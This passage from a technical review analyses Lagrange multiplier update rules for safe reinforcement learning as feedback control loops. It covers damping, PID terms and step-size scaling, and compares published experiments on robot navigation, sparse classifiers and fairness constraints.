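$$x_{\max} = \frac{D}{\sqrt{KST}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-\zeta\arccos\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

The exponential factor is 0.37 at critical damping and approaches 1 as the damping goes to zero. The first excursion therefore shrinks roughly as $D/\sqrt{KST}$ when $K$ is large. The next table uses $D = 40$, $S = 50$ and $T = 20$.

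| $K$ | Damping ratio | Highest violation | First dip below the limit | Sum of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 22 | 3.6 | 800 |
| 0.004 | 0.25 | 14 | 6.3 | 200 |
| 0.016 | 0.125 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 50 |

(The sum counts dips as negative. It equals $D/(KS)$, because λ has to rise by $D/S$ in total.)

Damping gets worse with each row. The dip is 16% of the first peak at $K = 0.001$ and 67% at $K = 0.016$. But the first peak shrinks, so the cost stays closer to the limit overall. The cycles also shorten, from 145 updates at $K = 0.001$ to 65 and then 32, which agrees with the sweep. These figures assume no dead time. Two updates of dead time would make the last row unstable.

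Agents usually improve gradually, which favours a high $K$ even more. If $J_0$ rises by $r$ per update, λ has to rise by $r/S$ per update to keep pace, and it does so only if the cost is

$$x = \frac{r}{KS}$$

above the limit. This violation lasts as long as the improvement does. With $r = 0.2$ it is 16 units at $K = 0.00025$, 4 units at 0.001 and 1 unit at 0.004.

Baelde conjectures a different explanation. The agent's improvement disturbs the loop at certain frequencies, and the loop's own frequency rises with $\sqrt K$ until it leaves that range. If so, the swings should first grow with $K$ and then shrink. In the two-equation model, if $J_0$ oscillates with amplitude $D$ and frequency ω, the cost oscillates with amplitude

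$$\frac{D\,\omega}{\sqrt{(KS - T\omega^2)^2 + \omega^2}}.$$

This does peak, at $KS = T\omega^2$, where it equals $D$. For slow changes, the rise before the peak is too small to notice, so a sweep would show only the decline. For example, if $J_0$ goes through a cycle in 500 updates, the cost swings by 0.97$D$ with λ frozen, by $D$ at the peak (near $K = 0.00006$) and by 0.26$D$ at $K = 0.001$. Baelde suggests repeating the sweep to look for the rise, which would be easier to see with a fast disturbance.

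Disturbances such as sampling noise or a sudden change in the environment can also change the measured cost directly, without first changing the policy. In the model, the loop amplifies such disturbances at its own frequency by a factor of $\sqrt{1+KST}$, which is 1.4 at $K = 0.001$ and 4.1 at $K = 0.016$. Baelde analysed this case with a constraint level that moves up and down, and found that the multiplier's worst swing grows in proportion to the ratio of the two step sizes. That result is compatible with the sweep, because a high $K$ suppresses slow drift from learning but amplifies faster disturbances that reach the measurement directly.

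### Why a high gain lost reward

To investigate the falling returns, Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. They compared the plain rule at $K = 0.001$ and $K = 0.1$ with a proportional-integral rule at $K = 0.001$, over 40 million steps (about 3,000 iterations). Under the plain rule, cost oscillated at the lower gain. The higher gain removed the oscillations but reduced long-run reward.

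They then plotted $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the weight of cost in the policy update, over the first 500 iterations. Setting $K = 0.1$ "slams the control to the extremes". The policy learns almost nothing about reward when $u$ is near 1 and almost nothing about safety when $u$ is near 0. With the proportional term, $u$ was fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward at every iteration.

Their settings divide costs by ten. If this applies to the controller's input as well, a batch that is 50 units over the limit raises λ from 0 to 0.5 in a single update at $K = 0.1$, which gives cost a third of the weight. At $K = 0.001$, the same batch gives it 0.5%.

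Noise is one likely reason for the swings in $u$, since only about 13 episodes end in each batch. Delay is another. At 128 steps per iteration, an episode lasts about eight iterations, so its total cost is about four iterations out of date on average. This dead time limits how large $K$ can be, and $K = 0.1$ may have exceeded that limit. The cost curves might not show this, because Stooke and colleagues smoothed them. Both noise and delay would make a high gain reduce reward, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

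### What the proportional and derivative terms add

With a proportional term, the multiplier is the running sum plus $K_P$ times the current violation. The spring equation becomes

$$T x'' + (1 + K_P S)\,x' + KS\,x = 0, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1 + K_P S}{2\sqrt{KST}}.$$

The proportional term appears only in the friction, so it adds damping without stiffening the spring. It lets λ respond quickly to a violation without that response accumulating. For the table's disturbance of 40 with $K = 0.001$, setting $K_P = 0.02$ raises the damping ratio from 0.5 to 1, lowers the highest violation from 22 to 15, and keeps the cost from dipping below the limit. With the integral term alone, holding the violation to 15 takes a $K$ of nearly 0.004, and the cost then dips 6 units below the limit.

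In another test, on the same button task at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, Stooke and colleagues used $K = 0.01$. Cost and return both oscillated under the plain rule, and setting $K_P$ to 1 damped the oscillations. The proportional signal was noisy, so they smoothed it with a moving average that gives 95% of the weight to past values. This makes the signal about 19 iterations old on average, so the controller responded more slowly than the formula suggests, but it still damped the oscillations.

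They also tested a derivative term, which raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit. They compared each cost with the one from 15 iterations earlier and ignored decreases, so the term never slows a return to safety. On the button task, the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained under both the plain and the proportional-integral rules, and made the cost approach the limit more slowly. In two other runs, they raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit.

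The model reproduces the slower approach. A derivative term of strength $K_D$ raises the coefficient of $x''$ from $T$ to $T + K_D S$, as though the policy were heavier. After a jump in $J_0$, the violation begins to rise at $D/(T + K_D S)$ instead of $D/T$. The larger coefficient also lowers the damping ratio, so the derivative term works best together with a proportional one. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

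### The scale of the rewards

No value of $K$ is right for all tasks, because larger rewards lower the cost sensitivity $S$. Multiplying all rewards by ρ therefore requires multiplying every gain and the initial λ by ρ to keep training the same.

Stooke and colleagues confirmed this with the plain dual update. Training looked the same at $K = 0.1$ with rewards multiplied by 10, at $K = 0.01$ with the original rewards, and at $K = 0.001$ with rewards divided by 10. The reward scale can also change during a run as the agent finds more reward, so a gain that worked at the start may be wrong later.

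Their remedy is to multiply the cost gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert},$$

the ratio of the lengths of the two policy gradients, smoothed over iterations. At λ = 1, reward and cost then push equally hard on the policy whatever their units. With this correction, learning curves for the point robot were nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. They tried another ratio, based on how much each gradient changes the policy's action probabilities, and it worked less evenly.

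The correction removes the effect of units but not other differences between tasks. Spoor and colleagues still found such differences in their sweeps after a similar rescaling.

Suitable step sizes can differ widely between environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier between episodes during deployment, with a step size equal to the multiplier's upper bound. To find the bound, it tries fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeps the largest one up to which the return stays above 75% of its unpenalised value. This gave 1 in a grid world, 10 for two of the simulated robots and 30 for two others. Violations are measured relative to the largest budget in each environment, so a violation as large as that budget would move λ across its whole range in one update. In practice, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the bound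 and then declined slowly.

Tying the step size to a sweep removes the guesswork about units but brings back the expense that the dual update avoids.

### Step sizes that adapt

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, left the multiplier's step size alone and adapted the policy's. They noticed that the best learning rate for the policy depends on λ. On a task in which a simulated car runs along a track, a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 with λ fixed at 1, and the reverse was true at λ = 5. A larger λ makes the Lagrangian's gradient change faster as the policy moves, so the policy should take smaller steps. They propose two rules,

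$$\eta = \frac{H_1}{\lambda + H_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta = \frac{H_1'}{(\lambda + H_2')^2}.$$

With their settings, the rates start at 0.00033 and 0.00042 for λ = 0, and both fall to about 0.00012 at λ = 5.

They compared the rules with four constant rates on four simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and five runs each. The adaptive rules beat every constant rate on two tasks and about matched the best one on the other two. When they varied the settings over a twentyfold range on the car task, the average return was 529 and 531 for the two adaptive rules and 514 for a constant rate. The adaptive rules' return also varied less than half as much. The average costs were 11.0 and 9.9 for the adaptive rules and 9.0 for the constant rate, so the first adaptive rule slightly exceeded the limit. All runs used a PID controller for λ, so the results may not carry over to the plain dual update.

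In the control view, a lower policy learning rate means a larger $T$. If the rate falls to a third as λ rises, $T$ triples and the damping ratio falls by about 40%, unless $K$ falls too. Dividing the gradient by 1 + λ, which is more common, has the same effect on plain gradient steps as the first rule with $H_2 = 1$. It makes little difference with Adam, which cancels slow changes in gradient size but not changes in the learning rate.

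Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that shows what a multiplier's step size has to balance. After $N$ updates, the best λ so far is within

$$\frac{(\lambda_0 - \lambda^*)^2}{2KN} + \frac{K G^2}{2} + (\text{average policy error})$$

of the optimum of the dual problem, where $G$ is the largest possible violation. The first term is large if $K$ is too small for λ to get where it needs to go. The second is large if $K$ is big enough to throw λ past its target. Their sum is smallest at $K = |\lambda_0 - \lambda^*|/(G\sqrt N)$. In the running example, with $\lambda^* = 1.5$, $G = 75$ and 1,750 updates, that is about 0.0005, twice the critical gain. The policy error also tends to grow when λ moves faster than the policy can follow, which argues for a somewhat smaller value. The formula contains λ\*, however, so it cannot set $K$ in advance.

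Two methods from 2026 avoid a hand-chosen step size. Yu and colleagues compute λ from the current batch alone, using a short numerical search. The search minimises a function that includes the term $\lambda^2/2\beta$, where β acts as a gain. A larger β lowers their bound on the steady-state violation but makes λ more sensitive to the policy, and their convergence proof limits that sensitivity. λ can also rise before the cost reaches its limit. If all episodes have the same cost, λ becomes positive at half the limit, or 12.5 for a limit of 25. Zhang and colleagues use their disturbance observer to adjust the update as training changes, aiming to avoid retuning for each task.

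Changing $K$ during a run can amplify the loop's oscillation if the policy's step size stays fixed. Baelde considers an environment in which the cost sensitivity rises and falls periodically, as it does for an advertising budget when traffic changes between night and evening. Lowering $K$ when sensitivity is high keeps the strength of the dual update constant, but the strength of the policy update still varies. This mismatch can amplify the oscillation when the environment's cycle is half as long as the loop's own. In a numerical example with a step-size ratio of 100 and a 30% variation in the policy update alone, the oscillation doubled in size about every 2,300 updates. With the same 30% variation in both updates, it died out. Baelde therefore recommends changing both step sizes by the same schedule.

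## How well the control model predicts training

If the swings in cost come from too little damping, a multiplier rule with more damping should shrink them without any change to how the policy trains. Stooke and colleagues saw this effect on four robot tasks when they varied the proportional gain. Later studies of other controllers and problems had more mixed results.

### What added damping should do

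Sohrabi and colleagues worked out the smallest case, a model with one weight and one constraint. Let $a$ be the curvature of the Lagrangian, $c$ the change in cost per unit of weight, and $K_P$ the strength of the proportional term. With a policy step size of 1, the violation obeys

$$x'' + (a + K_P c^2)\,x' + K c^2\,x = 0.$$

This is the earlier spring equation with a proportional term, written for one weight. For $a = c = K = 1$, it predicts the following.

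| $K_P$ | Damping ratio | Behaviour of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | swings keep their size |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | swings shrink slowly |
| 0 | 0.5 | swings shrink twice as fast |
| 1 | 1 | settles fastest, without overshoot |
| 3 | 2 | no overshoot, but settles about four times more slowly than at $K_P = 1$ |

The model therefore predicts that raising $K_P$ will first reduce overshoot and then, at higher values, slow the approach to the limit. Ordinary momentum on the multiplier amounts to a mildly negative $K_P$, which should worsen the overshoot without causing divergence.

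With no smoothing, each update changes λ by $K$ times the violation, as in the plain rule, plus a contribution from the proportional term of $K_P$ times the change in the violation since the last update. Suppose $K = 0.01$, $K_P = 0.04$, and the last violation was 30. If the violation rises to 35, λ rises by 0.55 instead of the 0.35 of the plain rule. If it falls to 28, λ rises by only 0.20. If it falls to 20, λ drops by 0.20 even though the policy is still over the limit, whereas the plain rule would keep raising λ until the violation reached zero.

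### Three problems outside reinforcement learning

Sohrabi and colleagues tested their controller on three supervised-learning problems. The controller is a proportional-integral rule whose proportional term can act on a moving average of the constraint violation.

The cleanest case is the small classification problem on which gradient ascent, momentum and Adam all missed the optimal multipliers. The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap. The data were 70 measurements of two species of iris, each with its own constraint and multiplier. Each method used the best settings from a grid search, and every method that did not diverge classified all the points correctly. Only the proportional-integral rule also found the optimal multipliers, and it needed a $K_P$ of at least 1. Higher values of $K_P$ widened the range of integral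 gains that worked and allowed larger ones.

The second problem was the image classifier on which plain gradient ascent left layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below their target of keeping 30% of connections. With the same integral gain and $K_P = 8$ in every layer, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the target and 0.1 above it. Training accuracy rose from 92.0% to 95.1% and test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%, because the network no longer lost connections that the constraint allowed.

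The damping ratio with a proportional term, $(1 + K_P S)/(2\sqrt{KST})$, may explain why one gain suited layers that had behaved so differently. Without that term, damping falls as a layer's sensitivity $S$ rises, but with it, damping rises with sensitivity once $K_P S$ is above 1. For $K = 0.001$, $T = 20$ and layers with sensitivities of 10, 50 and 250, the damping ratios are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 under the plain rule, and 2.2, 3.0 and 5.8 with $K_P = 0.1$. With the proportional term, none of the layers overshoots, and they settle at similar speeds, with time constants between about 100 and 190 updates.

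In a version with one constraint for the whole network, raising $K_P$ steadily reduced the overshoot, but high enough values left the network too dense at the end of training. The equation also predicts this, since an overdamped loop may respond too slowly to meet the constraint before training ends. However, the comparison held the step size fixed, and gradient ascent might have done better with a smaller one.

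The fairness experiment is less favourable. A network predicted an outcome from census data, and its rate of positive predictions had to be the same for ten groups defined by race and gender. Gradient ascent cut the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%, and no controller went lower. Without smoothing, the proportional rule made the multipliers unstable, and a larger $K_P$ made the instability worse. Sohrabi and colleagues attribute this to noise, which the proportional term passes straight into the multiplier.

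Smoothing with a weight of 0.99 on past violations removed the instability. The violation then fell faster than under gradient ascent, and training accuracy was 92.4% instead of 89%. But this average lags by about 99 updates, and over much shorter periods it behaves like a second running sum, so the improvement may have come from faster integration rather than damping. On the support vector machine, where there is no measurement noise, a smoothing weight of 0.9 stopped the rule from converging at every setting tested. Smoothing reduces noise but delays the damping, so the best weight depends on how noisy the constraint is.

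All three tests support the diagnosis in problems with a fixed training set. In reinforcement learning, the data change with the policy, and measured costs are usually noisier than a violation measured over a whole dataset.

### A controller that estimates disturbances

Zhang and colleagues tested their controller in reinforcement learning. It combines a disturbance observer, meant to correct the lag of integral control behind a changing policy, with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. With a starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and the middle of the five rates of decrease they tested, the target is about 67 after 10 updates, 40 after 20 and 25 after 50.

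Their theorem compares the observer's estimate of the disturbance with the estimate an integral term gives. If the disturbance oscillates at frequency ω and the observer's gain is $\omega_o$, the observer misses a fraction

$$\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + \omega_o^2}}$$

of it. With $\omega_o = 1$ and a cycle of 160 updates, that is about 3.9%. The theorem says that the integral estimate is worse at every frequency, and the algebra bears this out. With their default gains, though, the integral estimate misses only 4.6% of the same slow disturbance.

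The comparison is also limited because both estimates come from the same closed loop, which the new rule controls. The theorem therefore does not compare training under the new rule with training under the classical rule.

The proof of the second half of the theorem, on phase lag, incorrectly uses $\arctan(\omega/\omega_o)$ as the phase angle of the error. The correct angle is $\arctan(\omega_o/\omega)$, and with it the stated ordering holds only for slow disturbances. At the default gains, these are disturbances with cycles longer than about 20 updates, whatever the observer's gain.

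The assumptions are also strong. The disturbance may depend on the cost and its rate of change only within fixed bounds, and its time-varying part must be bounded, change at a bounded rate and eventually settle. One unit of λ must change the cost's acceleration by exactly one unit in every task. This excludes the cost sensitivity $S$, the quantity whose variation between tasks is hardest to handle. The main analysis also omits λ's floor at zero and any cap on it.

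The experiments used OmniSafe with a cost limit of 25. In CarPush, a car pushes a box past hazards, and in RacecarGoal, a more agile car drives to goals. The next table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit. TRPO is on-policy, like PPO, while DDPG and TD3 are off-policy.

| Policy algorithm | CarPush: classical | PID | New rule | RacecarGoal: classical | PID | New rule |
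|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

The methods rank as the diagnosis predicts. PID beat the classical rule in seven of the eight comparisons, and the new rule had the lowest violation rate in all eight. The sizes of the improvements are much less certain. For PPO, the standard deviations are between 11 and 25 points. TRPO with the classical rule on RacecarGoal violated the limit 64% of the time in the main comparison and 87% in the sensitivity test, a gap as large as many of the improvements. On RacecarGoal, the two off-policy methods hardly benefited.

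It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues show that their rule is algebraically a PID controller with a moving target. Their formulas give it a derivative gain of about 1 when $\omega_o = 1$ and an integral gain of 0.1, while the PID baseline used 0.01 for both. A PID baseline with matching gains would have isolated the effect of the observer's online tuning. Their ablation partly separates the causes. With PPO on RacecarGoal, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the observer gain raised it to 54%, so both parts mattered and the target apparently mattered more. Ordinary PID had a violation rate of 79%.

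The violation rate is a poor measure of damping because it also falls when the average cost falls. A loop whose cost swings just as widely around a lower average would violate the limit less often. On CarPush, where the limit was 25, TRPO with the new rule averaged a cost of 20.5, while the classical version averaged 31. A settled integral controller should hold the cost at 25, so an average of 20.5 suggests that something else lowered it. This may be the derivative term, which responds only to rising costs and therefore adds to λ on average when the signal is noisy.

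Nor did the new rule escape tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 moved PPO's violation rate from 20% to 70%.

### A proportional term that did not help

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025) gives less encouraging evidence. It is a version of the sweep study that earlier sections drew on, and it compares gradient ascent with a proportional-integral rule on four navigation tasks, with six seeds each. The table gives the best return at which the cost was within the limit, and the percentage of time the cost was over the limit after first coming down to it.

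| Task | Gradient ascent: return | Time over limit | Proportional-integral: return | Time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 45% | 47.8 | 17% |
| Goal | 18.8 | 47% | never reached the limit | – |
| Button | 5.2 | 24% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Push | 3.0 | 21% | 3.6 | 2% |

The proportional-integral rule gave smoother multipliers throughout, but it was clearly better on only two tasks and failed on one. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control "shifts the problem of stability rather than solves it", because its gains need as much tuning as the step size did.

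The revised version of March 2026, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the study to eight tasks and 2,480 training runs. It found no update rule that was consistently best. The plain rule's final costs, reported earlier, were slightly closer to the limit on average.

This is probably weak evidence against the control model, because the experiment in effect compared a slow integrator with a fast one. Both versions tested a single setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, while gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035. With $S = 50$, a $K_P$ of 0.0001 raises the damping coefficient from 1 to 1.005, a change too small to detect. The smoother multipliers therefore probably came from the much smaller integral gain.

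The model predicts that a slow integrator will cause a long unsafe phase wherever λ has far to rise. Even if the cost stayed at twice the limit, a gain of 0.0001 would raise λ by only 0.0025 per update, or 4.4 over 1,750 updates. Adam with a step size of 0.035 could raise it by the same amount in about 125 updates. Spoor and colleagues report that the optimal multiplier rises from the circle task to goal to button, then drops for push. They swept fixed multipliers up to 2 for circle, 7.5 for goal, 8 for button and 3 for push. The slow integrator did well on circle and push, and badly on goal and button.

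That pattern fits the model, although it comes from only four tasks and the fit was found after the results were known. The practical conclusion of Spoor and colleagues still holds, since the model also implies that gains must suit the task. Their data cannot show whether a proportional term of a useful size would have helped.

### One gain for different tasks

Spoor and colleagues sweep fixed multipliers on each task, plot final cost against λ, and call the curve a λ-profile. Its slope where it crosses the cost limit is the cost sensitivity $S$. The crossing point differs from task to task.

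Suppose two tasks both have a cost of 60 at λ = 0, and the cost falls linearly with λ to the limit of 25. The first task reaches the limit at λ = 0.5, so $S = 70$, and the second at λ = 5, so $S = 7$. With the same gain $K = 0.001$ and $T = 20$ for both, the first has a damping ratio of 0.42 and overshoots by 23% after a sudden start. The second has a damping ratio of 1.3 and does not overshoot, but its violation shrinks with a time constant of about 120 updates. Multiplying $K$ by ten would speed up the second task's response but reduce the first task's damping ratio to 0.13.

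$S$ also depends on the limit within a single task, because cost cannot fall below zero and the profile has to flatten as cost approaches it. Suppose the cost is $100\,e^{-\lambda}$. The magnitude of its slope equals the cost, so $S$ is 50 at a limit of 50, 25 at a limit of 25 and 10 at a limit of 10. With $K = 0.001$, the damping ratios at these limits are 0.5, 0.71 and 1.1, so gains tuned for a loose limit would be too slow for a strict one.

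Spoor and colleagues also found that return rose almost in a straight line with cost as they varied the cost limit. If the line were perfectly straight, each extra unit of cost would add the same amount of return, so the best policy would jump from one extreme to the other at a single multiplier, as in the two-policy example, and $S$ would be effectively infinite there. Real profiles are smoother, perhaps because training is noisy and finite, but a nearly straight trade-off suggests that $S$ may be very large near the limit and small everywhere else. Spoor and colleagues are unsure whether the straight line comes from how these tasks define reward and cost.

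### What the model takes for granted

The two-equation model assumes that a higher λ always lowers the cost. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Fischer–Burmeister-based Multiplier Dynamics in Inequality-Constrained Optimization*, give a problem with two weights in which this fails. The task is to minimise

$$-x_1 + \tfrac12\left(x_1^2 + 4x_1x_2 + x_2^2\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 \le 0,$$

so $x_1$ plays the part of the violation. The solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with a multiplier of 1. For any fixed λ, the gradient vanishes only at $x_1 = (\lambda - 1)/3$, which increases with λ. The point is also unstable, so a policy trained at a fixed λ would drift away from it.

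Liu and Hu show that integral control is stable near the solution of this problem only if $K$ is above 6, so the usual advice to keep the multiplier slow is wrong here. A fast multiplier corrects $x_1$ before $x_2$ has moved much, and $x_2$ settles by itself once $x_1$ is held at zero. A slow multiplier gives $x_2$ time to diverge. It is not known whether deep reinforcement learning has equilibria of this kind.

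Other results from the one-weight model also hold with many weights. For one active constraint, Liu and Hu prove that some integral gain stabilises the loop exactly when the friction coefficient from the one-weight equation, $a + K_P c^2$, is positive, where $a$ is now the curvature in the direction in which the constraint changes fastest. They also show that the swings decay at a rate of at most half this coefficient, however large the integral gain, which matches the earlier result that raising $K$ does not speed up settling. If the weights that don't affect the constraint adapt more slowly than this, they limit the settling speed instead.

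The model also assumes that $S$ and $T$ stay constant throughout a run. The profiles suggest that $S$ changes as the cost falls, and the policy's shrinking randomness lengthens $T$. The model further assumes that, at equilibrium, the cost and policy are the same whether λ reached its value through feedback or was fixed there from the start. In the October 2025 experiments, this was roughly true for the circle and goal tasks, but on the button and push tasks, gradient ascent reached higher returns than training with the best fixed multiplier. Spoor and colleagues explain that gradient ascent first lets the agent pursue reward and only later corrects its cost. A linear model doesn't capture how this order affects learning, so it can predict when the cost will overshoot but not which policy the agent will have learned by the end.

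The control model also needs the noise in the measured cost to be small, because its equations treat the measured cost as the real cost. Zhang and colleagues bound how fast the disturbance can appear to change from one update to the next. One part of the bound depends on how far the policy may move. Another depends on sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes per batch would halve that part.

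With several constraints, the model treats each multiplier as a separate loop, but the loops interact if the same change in the policy affects several costs. Suppose two constraints each have $S = 50$, and raising either multiplier also lowers the other constraint's cost by 45 per unit. When both costs are too high, both multipliers rise and their effects add, so the effective sensitivity is 95. When one cost is too high and the other too low, the multipliers move in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel, so the effective sensitivity is 5. With $K = 0.001$ and $T = 20$, the damping ratio is 0.36 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The costs oscillate in the first case, while in the second the error takes about 180 updates to shrink by 63%.

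Liu and Hu find the same kind of dependence in general. How the designer divides the integral gain among active constraints changes the directions of oscillation and their damping. The ten fairness constraints and the 70 constraints of the support vector machine are loops of this type, so the success of one $K_P$ there supports proportional control more than it supports the single-loop model.

### The same loop as a two-player game

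Much of the optimisation literature describes Lagrangian training without control theory, as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy to raise the Lagrangian and the other picks λ to lower it. The solution is a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Sohrabi and colleagues use both the game and control descriptions.

Write $u$ for the distance of a single weight from its solution and $v$ for that of λ. If both players follow their gradients with equal step sizes, then near the solution

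$$u' = -a\,u - c\,v, \qquad v' = c\,u.$$

The terms with $c$ give a velocity of $(-cv,\ cu)$, which is at right angles to the position $(u, v)$, so they move the pair around the solution without bringing it closer. Only the term $-a\,u$ pulls the pair inward. If the curvature $a$ is small compared with $c$, the pair mostly circles the solution.

These equations are equivalent to those of the control model. The violation is $x = c\,u$, and the pair obeys the same spring equation with the same damping ratio. An underdamped integral loop in control theory corresponds to a gradient field dominated by rotation in game theory. Both accounts predict the same cost curve here.

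The equivalence extends beyond a single weight. In *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization*, Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) prove that integral control of the multipliers is the classical saddle-point method of Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa, and that adding a proportional term gives the same method on the augmented Lagrangian. Subtracting the proportional part from λ converts one description into the other without changing the policy's path. A derivative term slows the policy's movement in directions that change the constraint, and as its gain grows without limit, the constraint's value stops changing. For strongly convex objectives with linear constraints, they prove exponential convergence for every positive integral gain and any non-negative proportional and derivative gains. In the two-equation model, too, an integral loop without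 dead time always settles. The proof covers only equality constraints, and Centorrino and colleagues extend the correspondence to inequalities in *SPPID*.

In the game account, the policy and the multiplier are both players, so a natural fix is to change both updates, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with optimistic gradients. The control account instead treats the policy's training as a black box and changes only the multiplier's update rule. This helps when a team wants to add a constraint without altering a carefully tuned training recipe, which is the reason Sohrabi and colleagues give for changing only the multiplier.

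Game theory also justifies resetting the multiplier to zero once the constraint is strictly satisfied, because zero is then the λ player's best response, though the reset looks suspect from the standpoint of control theory. On the image classifier, Sohrabi and colleagues found that resets worked nearly as well as their controller, with layers at most 1.2 points over the target and a test accuracy of 85.3%. Resets did badly on the support vector machine, where the binding constraints sit exactly at their limits. A momentary dip below the limit, or a rounding error, erases a multiplier that the solution needs, whereas a controller that lowers λ gradually avoids this problem.

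The game account better explains tasks with no damping. In the two-policy example, reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent uses the unsafe policy, so no curvature pulls the players toward the equilibrium, and they circle it even with perfect measurements. The two-equation model assumes a policy that settles whenever λ is constant, so it covers this case only in the limit where $T$ and $S$ both become infinite.

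Delay and drift, however, are much easier to describe as control problems than as a game. The standard game has fixed payoffs, and each player sees the exact current gradient, so it leaves out a cost critic that underestimates by 10 units, an average over old episodes, and an agent whose unconstrained cost keeps rising as it learns. Game theorists can add delayed gradients to their equations, but they would then be calculating the same phase lags as in control theory.
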